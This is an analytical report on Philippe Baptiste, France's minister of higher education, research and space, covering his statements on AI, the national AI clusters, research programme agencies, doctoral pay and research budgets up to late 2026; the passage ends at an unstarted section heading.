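# Philippe Baptiste on French AI research strategy and funding

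## Philippe Baptiste's role and view of AI in research

Philippe Baptiste, born in 1972, is a French computer scientist and the country's minister of higher education, research and space. He has been in charge of universities and public research since December 2024. In that time, AI has become one of the French government's main industrial priorities, with a summit in Paris, new funding and a new phase of the national AI strategy, which began in 2018. Baptiste oversees the laboratories and universities that do much of the research, but other offices provide much of the AI funding and make the big announcements.

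### Career

Baptiste took a doctorate at the University of Technology of Compiègne and became known for his work in combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best arrangement among too many possibilities for a computer to try one by one. The field has long been related to AI, but is fairly distant from the training of large language models. *Philippe Baptiste*, a biography from the organisers of the economics conference Les Rencontres Économiques, covers the rest of his scientific career. He joined CNRS, the national research body for all the sciences, in 1999, and spent 2000 to 2001 at IBM's Watson research centre. From 2002 to 2012 he taught at École polytechnique, an engineering school near Paris, where he headed the computer science laboratory.

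After that he moved between administration and business. He ran the strategy and innovation department of the ministry's research directorate from 2013, became deputy chief executive of CNRS in 2014, and was scientific director and then chief technology officer of the oil company Total in 2016 and 2017. In May 2017 he became chief of staff to Frédérique Vidal, then minister for higher education and research. He was therefore in the minister's office when the state launched its AI strategy in 2018, but it is unclear what part, if any, he had in it. He went on to advise Prime Minister Édouard Philippe and to work for the Boston Consulting Group. His declaration of interests to HATVP, the French authority for transparency in public life, also lists a CNRS salary as a research director for most of 2020. He headed the space agency CNES from April 2021.

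Baptiste joined François Bayrou's government on 23 December 2024 as a minister delegate, a junior post under the education minister, Élisabeth Borne. On 12 October 2025 the president made him a full minister in Sébastien Lecornu's government and added space to his title. He was still in office on 17 November 2026, when he defended the 2027 budget before a Senate committee during student protests (Barbarit, 2026, *Blocages d'universités*).

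In *Discours de passation des pouvoirs*, the speech he gave on taking over the ministry, Baptiste (2024) introduced himself as a researcher "first and foremost". He called digital technology and AI one of the major levers for preparing the country's future. His one example from AI research was weather forecasting work at Inria, the public institute for computer science. He said this work gave much richer results than the AI models of American "Big Tech". He named no model and gave no measurement, so the comparison is hard to check.

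### What the ministry controls and what it shares

Baptiste's ministry runs three programmes of the state budget, which he listed for deputies on 19 February 2025 in a hearing transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires culturelles et de l’éducation* (2025). One funds research bodies such as CNRS and Inria, another funds universities, and the third funds student life. Other ministries run the rest of the budget heading for research and higher education, which includes the dismantling of nuclear installations. Baptiste therefore influences AI slowly, through the institutions that employ its researchers. He also relies on the programme agencies, public research bodies that each set national priorities in one field.

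Baptiste does not hold the AI portfolio. When he arrived, it belonged to Clara Chappaz, who had been state secretary for AI in the previous government. She took part in the handover at the research ministry, but her post in the new government came under the economy ministry. Her successor, Anne Le Hénanff, also serves under the economy minister, as her full title shows in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026). Senators questioned Le Hénanff at a hearing on the government's AI strategy on 4 November 2026, according to *Souveraineté et emplois* (Molierac, 2026). Baptiste came to the Senate thirteen days later to talk about universities.

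France 2030, the 54-billion-euro state investment plan, pays for much of the AI strategy. The plan is under the prime minister's office, and Bruno Bonnell headed it during the Paris summit. Press releases from the Ministère de l’Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche about the plan's research programmes tend to name Baptiste, Chappaz and Bonnell together, so they are weak evidence of what Baptiste personally thinks. At other times Bonnell spoke alone, as when he presented the results of 35 AI projects during the summit (Secrétariat général pour l’investissement, *France 2030*, 2025).

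Larger sums come from higher up in government, such as the extra 655 million euros for AI that Lecornu announced on 16 June 2026 (franceinfo, *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires*, 2026). By October, the 2027 budget bill had no article on AI, and Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, could not clearly locate the 655 million in it. That may matter less than it seems, because the deputy Antoine Valentin places the sum inside France 2030 in a written question to Le Hénanff (Valentin, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*), and money that passes through a general investment plan need not have a line marked "AI". Without such a line, though, the sum is difficult for anyone outside government to follow.

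Research ministers shared responsibility for carrying out research policy before Baptiste took office. When the deputy Jean-Jacques Candelier asked an earlier research minister what her powers were, the answer to Candelier (2012) quoted a decree under which the minister proposes research policy but carries it out with the other ministers concerned.

The national AI strategy has had three phases, whose funding and aims are set out in *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), by the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle. The first, from 2018 to 2022, had 1.5 billion euros, which went mainly to research: four AI institutes, 180 research chairs, 300 doctoral programmes, a health data platform and the public supercomputer Jean Zay. The second, under way since 2022, had 1 billion euros from France 2030. It created nine university-led AI clusters, enlarged Jean Zay, put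 400 million euros into direct aid for public and private research, and aimed to raise the number of people trained in AI each year from 40,000 to 100,000. Bayrou's government announced the third on 6 February 2025. Its priorities are computing infrastructure, talent, wider use of AI and trustworthy AI, and Bayrou's foreword describes the aim as spreading AI throughout society. Research, the focus of the first phase, is one of several concerns in the third, which Baptiste inherited.

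### The Paris summit and the hearing of February 2025

The third phase came out just before the AI Action Summit, which President Emmanuel Macron convened in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Heads of government, company directors, researchers and campaign groups attended. A science conference, "AI, Science and Society", preceded the summit on 6 and 7 February at École polytechnique, with 94 speakers and more than 3,800 participants.

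Baptiste attended the conference, but there is no record of what he said, or whether he spoke. *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025), published by the organiser, Institut Polytechnique de Paris, lists him as one of three ministers present and quotes none of them. The report by the host school, École Polytechnique (2025), does not mention him. That April, the ministry's website carried two of his speeches, the handover address and a New Year's address of 30 January, but neither was from the conference. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the conference that current machine learning was limited and that he wanted systems that build a picture of the world instead of memorising data. Other speakers worried about the energy that large models consume. Baptiste later raised both themes, though nothing links his remarks to this event in particular.

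His fullest public statement on AI came on 19 February, at the National Assembly hearing. Jérémie Patrier-Leitus, a centre-right deputy, asked him how, from his experience as a researcher, AI would affect universities and laboratories. Baptiste answered that society was watching a wave come in, but that it had already reached the laboratories. He said few of his colleagues wrote papers without generative AI. He considered its effect on experimental work more important, and saw AI overturning materials science, biology, drug research and the handling of very large data sets. He added that this was "only the beginning".

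He concluded that universities could not go on designing courses as if AI did not exist, and that students should learn very early what it is, how its algorithms work and where its limits lie. Later in the hearing he argued on similar grounds for keeping medical training inside universities, since doctors will practise for forty years with fast-changing tools and so need contact with computing, mathematics and AI while they study. The ministry has since published *IA et Enseignement Supérieur*, in which Pascal, Taddei and colleagues make recommendations on AI training, among other things. Schools are outside Baptiste's remit. Lecornu announced that pupils in the first year of the lycée will have an hour of AI teaching a week from autumn 2027, according to RTL's *"Donner les clés" pour comprendre* (2026).

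In the remark that has aged worst, Baptiste told the deputies that AI only repeats and connects what already exists, "though with a grace superior to the parrot's". He said it therefore introduces and reproduces biases that students must learn to spot.

### Does AI only repeat and connect?

Read literally, the claim is now false. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the American company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof was the work of Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026). There was no earlier proof to repeat. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its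 release ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed the result with further computer checks ("Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

Baptiste's phrase "connecting what exists" fits the proof only in a loose sense, because any proof connects known results. In that sense it describes human mathematicians equally well and tells students nothing about AI. A defender of Baptiste could also point out that Alpöge steered the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis". But the steering is not much of a defence, because AI has also produced new results without it. Anthropic (October 2026) reported in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" that one of its models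 had found the core of a new algorithm for a famous logic problem with no human input. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had used as a foundation for other results. OpenAI's AI also refuted it, with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) recounted in "The Exponential Time Refutation". This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI only reproduces what is in its training data.

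Baptiste spoke well before either result, and a minister could not fairly be expected to foresee them, but his remark was shaky even at the time. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that Joëlle Barral had presented at the science conference about twelve days earlier, predicts the shapes of proteins that no laboratory has measured. Baptiste himself had just told the deputies that AI was transforming biology and materials science, which is hard to reconcile with comparing it to a parrot. His practical point about teaching students to look for bias holds whichever view of AI is right, because a model that can prove a new theorem can still reproduce prejudices from its training data.

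There is no known later statement in which Baptiste revises the remark. He could have done so at his two Senate hearings in 2026, on 30 June and 17 November. Public Sénat's summaries of the hearings, *Excellence des universités* (2026) and *Budget 2027* (2026), cover student selection, fees, university finances and France's decline in international research, but do not mention AI. The second hearing took place three days before Alpöge released the proof.

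### One year after the summit

The closest thing to an update is from 9 February 2026, when several Paris institutions held a conference at the Collège de France to take stock one year after the summit. The programme, Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *AI in Paris* (2026), lists Le Hénanff near the start and a fifteen-minute closing speech by Baptiste. No text of the speech has surfaced, but HEC Paris' *India Summit Asks If AI Can Scale Without Breaking Trust* (2026) includes comments he made to the school's magazine, *Dare*.

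In them he pointed to heavy public investment in research, above all in AI clusters such as the two in Paris, and then argued that France could not simply copy the dominant path of "hard and pure generative AI". He thought France would probably "hit a wall" if it competed with the United States and China on their terms, because of the energy required: "We simply can't continue with the models we have today". He was not forecasting that generative AI itself would stop improving. He wanted money to go to research that is competitive and feasible in its energy use.

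The conference offered some support for that argument. Vicky Kalogeiton, a professor at École polytechnique, builds image generators that need less data and computing power, which also makes it easier to know what a model has learned from. But when the magazine asked what decision-makers should hear, Kalogeiton said in part that "more compute can help a lot". The results in mathematics also support using more compute, since they came from an American firm's large generative models, which Baptiste thinks France cannot match. These results don't resolve his worry about the cost of competing, but they mean France would lose more by not competing.

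His energy argument is also in tension with his own government's effort to attract data centres. The strategy document of February 2025 advertised 35 sites for them and an abundant supply of low-carbon electricity, with net exports of 89 terawatt-hours in 2024. France could more plausibly claim a shortage of chips or capital than a shortage of power. Baptiste complained of data centres "dominating our space" while the government was looking for land to put them on. He may have meant the world's energy use rather than France's, but the printed comments are too short to tell.

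### Risk and regulation

Apart from energy, the dangers of AI that Baptiste has spoken about are ones he encounters as research minister. He opened the February 2025 hearing with disinformation, which he said social networks and sometimes AI amplify, and he presented research as the guarantee of accuracy. When the deputy Violette Spillebout asked how the ministry would promote sound use of AI and protect scientific integrity, he replied that the state should trust the scientific communities. The ministry could give them tools, such as open-source software and shared research data, but the decisions "must not be national". Researchers should set the rules field by field and across borders, for instance through their journals. This position is consistent with his promise to guarantee the independence of research, but it leaves the job to journals that already have to cope with a flood of fake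 papers, and he proposed no new measure to help them.

No remark by Baptiste has turned up on the loss of human control over advanced AI, the European Union's AI Act, or the national institute for AI evaluation and safety that Bayrou presented in February 2025 as the first in Europe. At the Collège de France, Antonin Bergeaud, an economist at HEC Paris, argued that Europe should keep its values on privacy and the environment but deregulate "a little bit in some directions" so that AI could spread. Baptiste's printed comments from that day do not address regulation.

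## AI clusters and national research programmes

France directs AI research money mainly by place, through large grants to the nine AI clusters, and by subject, through national programmes that pay laboratories across the country to work on the same topic. The clusters already existed when Baptiste became minister, and nearly everything he has said about steering research concerns the national programmes.

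### Choosing the clusters

The call for AI clusters opened on 15 June 2023, eighteen months before Baptiste took office. The national research funding agency (ANR) describes the selection in *IA Cluster*. The four AI institutes from the first phase of the national strategy could apply directly. Other candidates first had to send a letter of intent. Sixteen did, and eight of them submitted a full application.

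Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Antoine Bordes, a vice-president of the defence company Helsing, chaired the jury of sixteen that assessed the twelve full applications. Three jurors reported separately on each application. The jury then sent each team eight questions and held a 75-minute hearing with it. The criteria included training, research, governance, finance and environmental impact. Jurors with a conflict of interest could not see the file or attend the discussion. This rule mattered because French AI is a small field. For example, one juror worked for Thales, which co-funds two of the winners. The jury recommended nine applications and turned down three.

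Late in the selection, the government cut the budget to 360 million euros and shortened the grants from seven years to five. ANR puts the original budget at 500 million euros, while the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, puts it at 450 million in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The clusters mainly lost years of funding, since the yearly budget did not fall on either figure. Even 500 million over seven years is about 71 million a year, while 360 million over five is 72 million. Some teams still received much less than they requested. Grenoble asked for nearly 100 million euros and received 70 million, according to AEF info's *Clusters IA*.

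President Macron announced the winners on 21 May 2024. The prime minister signed the decision on 4 November, seven weeks before Baptiste's appointment.

| Cluster | Lead institution | Specialities | State grant (million euros) | Private co-funding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIRIE-PSAI | Université PSL, Paris | Health, society, digital humanities | 75 | 33 |
| MIAI | Université Grenoble Alpes | Systems, energy, industry | 70 | 36 |
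| Hi! PARIS | Institut Polytechnique de Paris and HEC Paris | Economics, business, engineering | 70 | 43 |
| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne Université | Law, society and ethics, health | 35 | 42 |
| ENACT | Universities of Lorraine and Strasbourg | Human-AI interaction, materials, health | 30 | 48 |
| DATAIA | Université Paris-Saclay | Physics, cancer | 20 | 220 |
| ANITI | Université de Toulouse | Aeronautics, transport | 20 | 20 |
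| 3IA Côte d'Azur | Université Côte d'Azur | Health, environment | 20 | 222 |
| SequoIA | Université de Rennes | Cybersecurity, environment | 20 | 45 |

The three largest grants make up 60% of the total. The call required co-funding of at least 20%, and the auditors found that companies had offered far more than that overall. If the percentages are shares of the state grant, which seems likely because some exceed 100%, DATAIA and 3IA Côte d'Azur would each bring in about 44 million euros from companies, more than any of the three clusters with the largest grants.

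Some of the companies that help to fund the AI clusters are foreign. Facebook France helps to pay for PRAIRIE-PSAI, Meta for PostGenAI@Paris and Huawei for MIAI. Foreign funding is normal in AI research, but it fits poorly with the language of national independence that Baptiste uses when he launches research programmes.

### How a cluster uses its grant

PostGenAI@Paris has 35 million euros over five years and a consortium of 16 academic institutions and more than 60 industrial partners. It does most of its work through 21 "collaborative acceleration programmes". Gérard Biau, who directs the Sorbonne centre that leads the cluster, told Science|Business that they are like interdisciplinary research chairs. Two researchers from different institutions lead each programme, working with other scientists and companies, and each includes some teaching. Some programmes work on the technology itself,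 such as autonomous vehicles or image-processing models, while others study AI in medicine or its effects on democracy. Even if the whole grant went to these programmes, they would average only about 1.7 million euros each.

DATAIA is organised similarly. It funds ordinary chairs with one or two lead researchers and "synergy chairs" with three or four from different disciplines. Companies can join a chair by paying for extra research. The cluster also supports start-ups and offers a new master's degree in trustworthy AI.

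Besides research, the state expects the clusters to deliver the planned rise to 100,000 people trained in AI each year by 2030. Doctoral students account for 1,400 of the extra places, and most of the rest are at bachelor's and master's level. This growth needs permanent teachers, but the Cour des comptes found that the grants mostly pay for temporary staff. It concluded that competitive calls are a poor way to build lasting courses. A separate 40 million euro scheme would have funded chairs on condition that universities created permanent posts, but the government postponed it to the third phase of the strategy.

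Baptiste has said little about the clusters. He did not mention them in his long parliamentary hearing of February 2025. His most direct known remark is the brief mention in HEC Paris's magazine a year later. HEC was a friendly audience, since it is a partner in one of the best-funded clusters. As far as is known, he has not publicly addressed the problem of temporary jobs in the clusters.

### PEPR IA and the limits of planning

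PEPR IA is the main national programme for AI research. It is led by three public bodies, the CNRS, Inria and the CEA, which works on energy (including nuclear), electronics and computing. The programme has 73 million euros for nine projects involving more than 50 teams. The projects study the mathematical foundations of AI, AI that needs little energy or runs inside devices, and AI that is trustworthy or spread across many machines.

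The programme's early output looks respectable. The Cour des comptes counted 150 researchers at work, 150 new doctoral students and nearly 90 accepted conference papers, two-thirds of them at leading conferences. The programme had received 25 million euros by the end of June 2025.

The choice of subjects is harder to defend. Officials and scientists began designing the programme in late 2021, and their wide consultation did not make generative AI a priority. They seem to have missed it rather than considered and rejected it, which is a basic risk of choosing research subjects years in advance. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The first money for PEPR IA followed in October 2023, nearly two years after the programme was announced, and by then the state was already setting up separate support for generative AI. A defender could still argue that it made sense to build on France's real strengths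 in low-energy and embedded AI, and Baptiste's later argument for research that is feasible in its energy use supports that view. No statement by Baptiste on PEPR IA has turned up.

Slow approval made the problem worse. The first funding commitments to the clusters came three years after the scheme was announced. The auditors blamed complicated decision-making and the habit of waiting for political announcements at yearly events such as VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. They accepted that careful assessment accounted for some of the delay.

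By 30 June 2025 the clusters had received 61 million of their 360 million euros, or 17%. These payments were roughly on schedule, since only about eight months of a five-year grant had passed. The serious delay came before the grants began. Because the grants were so new, the clusters probably explain little of France's rise from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025, which the auditors cite as a sign of progress. Under ANR's process, the clusters' results are due to be measured for the first time in 2026.

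### The programme agencies

In early 2024 the state created seven programme agencies to make national steering of research permanent. Philippe Gillet, a university professor, had recommended them in a report to the government, and Macron announced them in December 2023. One motive was France's failure to produce a Covid vaccine despite its scientific strengths.

Each agency is an extra task for an existing research body rather than a new organisation. That body must bring together the scientists in its field, look ahead and propose programmes to the state. Inria's agency covers software and algorithms, while the CEA's covers electronic components and digital infrastructure. Inria's is the largest, with more than two-thirds of the roughly 75 full-time posts that the agencies planned for 2025, according to the Cour des comptes' *Les agences de programmes* (2025).

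Inria holds an unusual number of roles in AI. It has coordinated the research side of the national strategy since 2019, helps to oversee the clusters, co-leads PEPR IA and designs new programmes. Its own researchers also work in several of the clusters. This gives the institute a good view of the whole field, but also lets it shape programmes from which its own teams may benefit. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 042* (2025), Nacer Meddah, who presented the audit court's findings on the agencies to deputies, described Inria's approach as more directive than that of the CNRS or the medical research body Inserm. He proposed tracking how much of each agency's funding goes to other institutions, which would be a sensible check.

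At the government's request, the agencies drew up a first batch of fifteen programmes between spring and autumn 2024, at a total cost of 355 million euros. The state made its decision in summer 2025, seven months late, a delay Meddah attributed to political instability and heavy procedures. France 2030 set aside 300 million euros, 55 million less than the agencies had proposed. In the AI strategy, any France 2030 investment above 15 million euros needs approval from the plan's executive committee and the prime minister, which takes several months. ANR manages the contracts and payments.

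### Baptiste's case for choosing

Baptiste defended the agencies at the Assemblée nationale hearing of 19 February 2025. He told deputies that the agencies identify strategic priorities and steer research essential to France and Europe. He thought this vital in fields such as AI, space, health and electronic components, where uncertainty and competition are high. He said France had to make choices to avoid *saupoudrage*, or spreading small sums over many projects.

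In the same hearing he called for a deep rethink of competitive calls for projects, which he described as the main way of funding research. He did not want to abolish them, and said they worked well at ANR and in European programmes, but he argued that not all money should have to come through a mechanism that "deeply annoys the scientific community". He presented this as part of a wider effort to cut bureaucracy. Simplification was again among his priorities in March, according to News Tank's *Atterrir à l'été 2025 pour la revoyure de la LPR* (2025).

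The agencies' programmes fit both arguments, since they concentrate money on chosen subjects and contain few calls. The clusters fit less well, because they came out of a long competition and PostGenAI@Paris divides its grant among 21 programmes. Even when there are few winners, the money can still be spread thinly if each winner has dozens of partners to satisfy.

Baptiste was more cautious about choosing between laboratories. In December 2024 Antoine Petit, then head of the CNRS, had proposed to label nearly a quarter of its 860 or so laboratories as "key labs" and give them stronger support for five years. News Tank's *Key labs* (2025) reports that universities and many laboratories objected, and that Baptiste announced a moratorium in January. He told deputies that the CNRS was entitled to its own scientific policy but had to discuss it with the ministry and fit it to the universities'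 plans. He also said that today's excellent laboratories would not necessarily be tomorrow's. This is a good argument, but it also applies to research subjects, as PEPR IA had already shown.

Baptiste's case also had a gap, because he was asking France to choose priorities without a current national research strategy, the document in which the state is supposed to set them out. French law requires the state to adopt a strategy and renew it every five years. The last one expired in 2020, and the Cour des comptes found in late 2025 that nothing had replaced it.

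### The programmes of 2025

On 12 June 2025, at VivaTech, Baptiste and two other ministers announced a 30-million-euro robotics research programme led by the CNRS. It covers how robots move, perceive, adapt and save energy, and pays for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and engineers. It aims to produce advanced prototypes that industry can take over. The government also told the Inria agency and the CEA's digital agency to follow key robotics technologies and build partnerships with companies. In the joint press release from the Secrétariat général pour l’investissement, Baptiste calls the combination of AI and robotics an unprecedented scientific challenge and says France has "all the tools" to take it on, but he does not explain why robotics was chosen for the money over another field.

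The fifteen agency programmes followed on 28 November, with 300 million euros in all. They range from livestock farming to nuclear fission, and several use AI as a tool, for instance to detect brain diseases early or to follow transplant patients. One will design AI accelerators, the chips that run large models. Inria's agency is responsible for two others that deal directly with AI and research:

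- The AI evaluation programme is to set up a national network for the evaluation and cybersecurity of AI. Evaluation means testing what a system can do and where it fails.
- AIKO, short for "AI for publication KnOwledge", is to provide AI tools, methods and infrastructure for finding and analysing scientific literature. The government wants these to be "sovereign", or under French control.

The announcement from the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement has only a line or so on each programme and no separate budgets, though the average is 20 million euros per programme. The evaluation programme matters most for AI safety, but it is frustratingly unclear whether it will test for dangerous abilities as well as ordinary reliability, or how it will work with the national institute for AI evaluation and safety.

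AIKO comes closest to following up on the tools for researchers that Baptiste mentioned in the February hearing. Better tools for analysing papers might help journals spot fake ones, although the government did not list this among AIKO's aims.

Baptiste presented the fifteen programmes as a matter of sovereignty, saying they would strengthen France's ability to "understand, innovate and decide in full independence". The release also describes free basic research as an indispensable foundation for such programmes, a pre-emptive reply to the complaint that targeted research crowds out curiosity-driven research. How convincing that reply is depends on how much money is left for basic research.

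### Who decides?

Auditors and trade unionists disagree about the agencies' small number of project calls. Meddah welcomed it because direct funding saves researchers time. Pierre Henriet, a deputy who reports on the research budget, agreed that this met a strong demand from scientists. But calls also give outsiders a way to get funding. In Le Snesup (2026), the magazine of a union of university staff, Stéphanie Rossano asks who wrote the programmes and who distributes the money if nobody can compete for it. She objects that appointed managers run the agencies with no link to elected scientific bodies, and that France 2030 gives the prime minister control of a large budget with little accountability to parliament.

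Her questions are fair. Researchers can dislike the paperwork of project calls and still want an open way to propose ideas. Baptiste's February argument addressed the paperwork but not access. One remedy would be to publish how each agency chooses its teams, and the audit court has already recommended common rules for running the agencies transparently.

The two sides also disagree about industry's role. Rossano sees the agencies as a way to bring companies into decisions about public research. Meddah thought companies had too small a part, since the agencies can run projects only between public bodies and mostly consult industry. He also warned that funding beyond the first 300 million euros was uncertain. Management costs take 20 to 25% of programme budgets, which he said matched the European average but had to be controlled.

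Baptiste is most directly involved in the argument over the future of the research bodies. In the February hearing, Arnaud Saint-Martin, a left-wing deputy, asked whether he planned to turn the CNRS into an *agence de moyens*, a body that funds research instead of doing it. Baptiste defended the usefulness of the CNRS but did not answer the question directly. By September 2026, according to Le Snesup, he had ruled out turning the national research bodies into funding agencies, after a draft report from the audit court that was not yet public.

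Baptiste's promise that institutes will keep their laboratories rules out the outcome the unions fear most, but it does not settle how much power the programme agencies should have. Macron had presented the agencies as a way to transform the research bodies, and Inria agreed a plan with the state in 2021 to become one. An institute that becomes an agency can keep its own laboratories and still gain a great deal of power over what other institutions' laboratories study.

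## Doctoral pay and research budgets

France 2030 funds most of the AI programmes, but the ordinary budget of Baptiste's ministry covers most of the salaries of permanent staff in French public laboratories. He told deputies on 28 October 2025 that this budget mainly pays for "grey matter". He also gave his main figures on doctoral students at that hearing (transcript in Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 8*, 2025).

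### Who pays for a doctorate in AI

A doctoral student in AI usually has an employment contract, and the employer depends on where the money comes from. Under a standard doctoral contract, a university or research body employs the student, normally for three years, with money from the ministry. An AI cluster or a national programme such as PEPR IA can use its grant to fund similar contracts on subjects that fit its plans. In a Cifre thesis, a company employs the student, who works partly there and partly in a public laboratory, and the state covers some of the company's cost.

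Baptiste said that pay under doctoral contracts would reach 2,300 euros a month before tax on 1 January 2026, up 28% from 1,800 euros five years earlier. French consumer prices rose by roughly 15% over the same period, so a student needed about 2,070 euros to keep up. That leaves a real gain of about 230 euros a month, or 11%, though Baptiste inherited most of it.

The last step probably took effect. It was already scheduled in March 2025, when Baptiste discussed it with News Tank (2025), and the government's 2026 budget bill included money for it. But no confirmation from after 1 January has turned up. Parliament was still debating the bill in mid-January, so if the increase took effect on time, it did so before Parliament had passed the budget meant to fund it.

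The schedule ends there. The finance ministry expects prices to rise by about 1.6% in 2027, according to News Tank's *PLF 2027* (2026), which would reduce the value of a frozen salary by about 37 euros a month. When asked about further increases in March 2025, Baptiste did not rule them out, but he considered doctoral pay "relatively decent" and thought the first years of a research career were the bigger problem.

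He may be right about that, but his budget did not obviously help. Hendrik Davi, a left-wing deputy who reports on research spending, said that the CNRS and the agricultural research institute Inrae had warned him they would offer fewer permanent posts. Better pay during a doctorate helps less if graduates then can't find jobs. In September 2026, a provisional Sénat report on universities still described French doctoral studies as stagnating and losing ground to other countries.

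Baptiste spoke more favourably of Cifre theses, calling them the first and best way to move research into industry because people who have worked on both sides carry the knowledge with them. The 2026 bill kept their funding at 73 million euros, with an eventual target of 2,050 new theses a year. At that rate, about 6,150 three-year theses would be under way at once, and the state would spend just under 12,000 euros a year on each. A doctoral contract costs 27,600 euros a year in gross pay alone. Cifre is therefore a cheap way for the state to support a doctorate, but companies must pay most of the cost and will only do so for subjects that interest them. Baptiste's figures cover every discipline, and he did not say how many of the theses were in AI.

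### The gap between 2.2% and 3% of GDP

Baptiste told the deputies that France has spent about 2.2% of its GDP on research for more than fifteen years, against a target of 3% set in 2000. He said Germany, the United States and South Korea were already well past that level. The 2.2% figure includes public and private research in all fields.

French GDP is about 3,000 billion euros, so the missing 0.8 points come to roughly 24 billion euros a year. The entire budget Baptiste was defending, including space, was 28.9 billion, so the state could hardly close the gap on its own.

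This is the best argument for Baptiste's view that companies are mainly to blame. At the Assemblée nationale hearing of February 2025, he said France was behind "largely" because companies invested too little. In October he repeated that the weakness was most visible in companies, but acknowledged that it also affected public spending. Davi blamed governments for treating research as something to cut when money is short. The two explanations are compatible, and the state already spends heavily on private research through the research tax credit. But a minister who mostly blames companies has less to explain about his own budget, which is the part he can influence.

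### The research programming law

The research programming law (LPR) of December 2020 sets out how much the state plans to increase public research spending each year until 2030. Parliament still has to approve the money in each annual budget, and a government short of cash can propose less than planned.

The LPR also has a review clause, under which the state assesses the law's funding path and can revise it. Baptiste activated it on 19 March 2025. He told News Tank that nearly 4 billion euros had reached researchers since the law began, and that a lecturer recruited with nine years' experience now earned 650 euros, or 25%, more a month. He wanted the review to make careers more attractive, simplify funding and get companies to contribute more. It was due to finish before the summer, but no published result has been found.

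He was careful about money. The remaining steps were 500 million and then 600 million euros a year, which he called very ambitious, and he would not commit himself to going faster. Seven months later the government's bill for 2026 proposed 120 million euros, excluding space, for a year in which the path called for 500 million. That is 24% of the planned step. (Even the full 500 million would have closed only about a fiftieth of the gap to 3% of GDP.)

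Supporters of the bill cited a much more favourable figure. Alexandre Portier, who reported on higher education, told deputies that it provided more than 80% of what the LPR had planned. His figure covered only the universities' programme, which received 87 million euros of a planned 107 million. The programme that funds the CNRS, Inria and the national research agency was supposed to grow by 361 million euros but got 44 million. Almost all of the shortfall therefore fell on the bodies that run much of France's public AI research.

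The Sénat's *PLF 2026* (2025), an opinion from its culture committee, described the bill as a holding budget that kept funding stable by giving up planned increases, including the LPR's. The Sénat's finance committee, by contrast, thought the bill preserved the growth of public research, but suggested shifting money towards strategic fields.

On 16 January 2026, while seeking a deal with the Socialists to avoid a vote of no confidence, Lecornu promised universities and research bodies enough money to respect the LPR after all, according to News Tank's *Budget 2026* (2026). It is unclear how much they got. Rounded figures published in July suggest that total funding for research and higher education ended up only about 100 million euros above the ceiling first planned for 2026, whereas returning to the LPR's path would have taken 380 million. If the government kept its promise, it probably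 moved some of the money from elsewhere in the same budget.

### Did budgets rise or fall?

Besides their dispute over the LPR promise, Baptiste and the opposition have argued over whether the budget went up or down.

At the February 2025 hearing, Marie Mesmeur, a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, said that funding for research and higher education had dropped from 31.83 billion euros in the 2024 budget to 30.90 billion in the 2025 bill. This was a fall of 930 million, or 1.5 billion after inflation, which she compared to the cost of 11,200 lecturers. Baptiste replied that universities, research and student life had not lost this money. He said that the 930 million fall covered the whole budget heading, that the cuts had fallen on other ministries' programmes, and that his own ministry's budget was up by 137 million.

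Baptiste had the stronger argument about where the cuts fell, but his answer doesn't show that laboratories were better off. The ministry's budget was about 26.8 billion euros, so 137 million is a rise of 0.5%, while Mesmeur's figures imply inflation of about 1.8%. Of the 300 million extra for universities, 200 million went on higher pension contributions. The CNRS also had to absorb a levy of about 100 million on its reserves. Virginie Duby-Muller, a deputy on the right who welcomed the government's effort, also said the money would not cover inflation.

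The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2026. The combined budget of the ministry's four programmes was to grow by about 213 million euros, or 0.7%. Baptiste said that higher pension contributions would cost universities and research bodies 270 million, and that the state would cover half of this for universities and "a little less" for research bodies. Davi gave lower figures for the state's share at the same Assemblée nationale hearing: 81 million of an estimated 200 million for universities, and 11.5 million of 67.7 million, or 17%, for research bodies. New health insurance for staff would cost about 60 million more, which the bill did not cover.

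The budget rose, but the money left for research and teaching after compulsory costs almost certainly fell. UDICE (2025), which represents large research universities, made this complaint about the 2026 bill. SNESUP-FSU (2025), the university staff union, warned that the bill would destroy jobs and close research programmes. In a newsletter the same month, SNESUP-FSU (2025) calculated that the LPR should have added a billion euros to the budget since 2024.

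Baptiste usually replies that the system already has money. In October 2025 he put the universities' cash reserves at 5.6 billion euros, with more than a billion of it free to spend, and said that only about 20% of institutions were really in difficulty at the end of a typical year. He is right to question the common claim that 80% are in deficit, which comes from the cautious budgets they adopt at the start of the year. His argument about the reserves is weaker, because much of the money is committed to research projects, as he accepts, and because universities can spend it only once, whereas they must make pension contributions every year. Portier, who supported asking universities to contribute, made much the same point.

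In 2026, laboratory directors, learned societies and others launched Recherche Publique 2027's *Appel des scientifiques*, an appeal against cuts to public research. About 9,450 people have signed it.

### The 655 million and the 2027 budget

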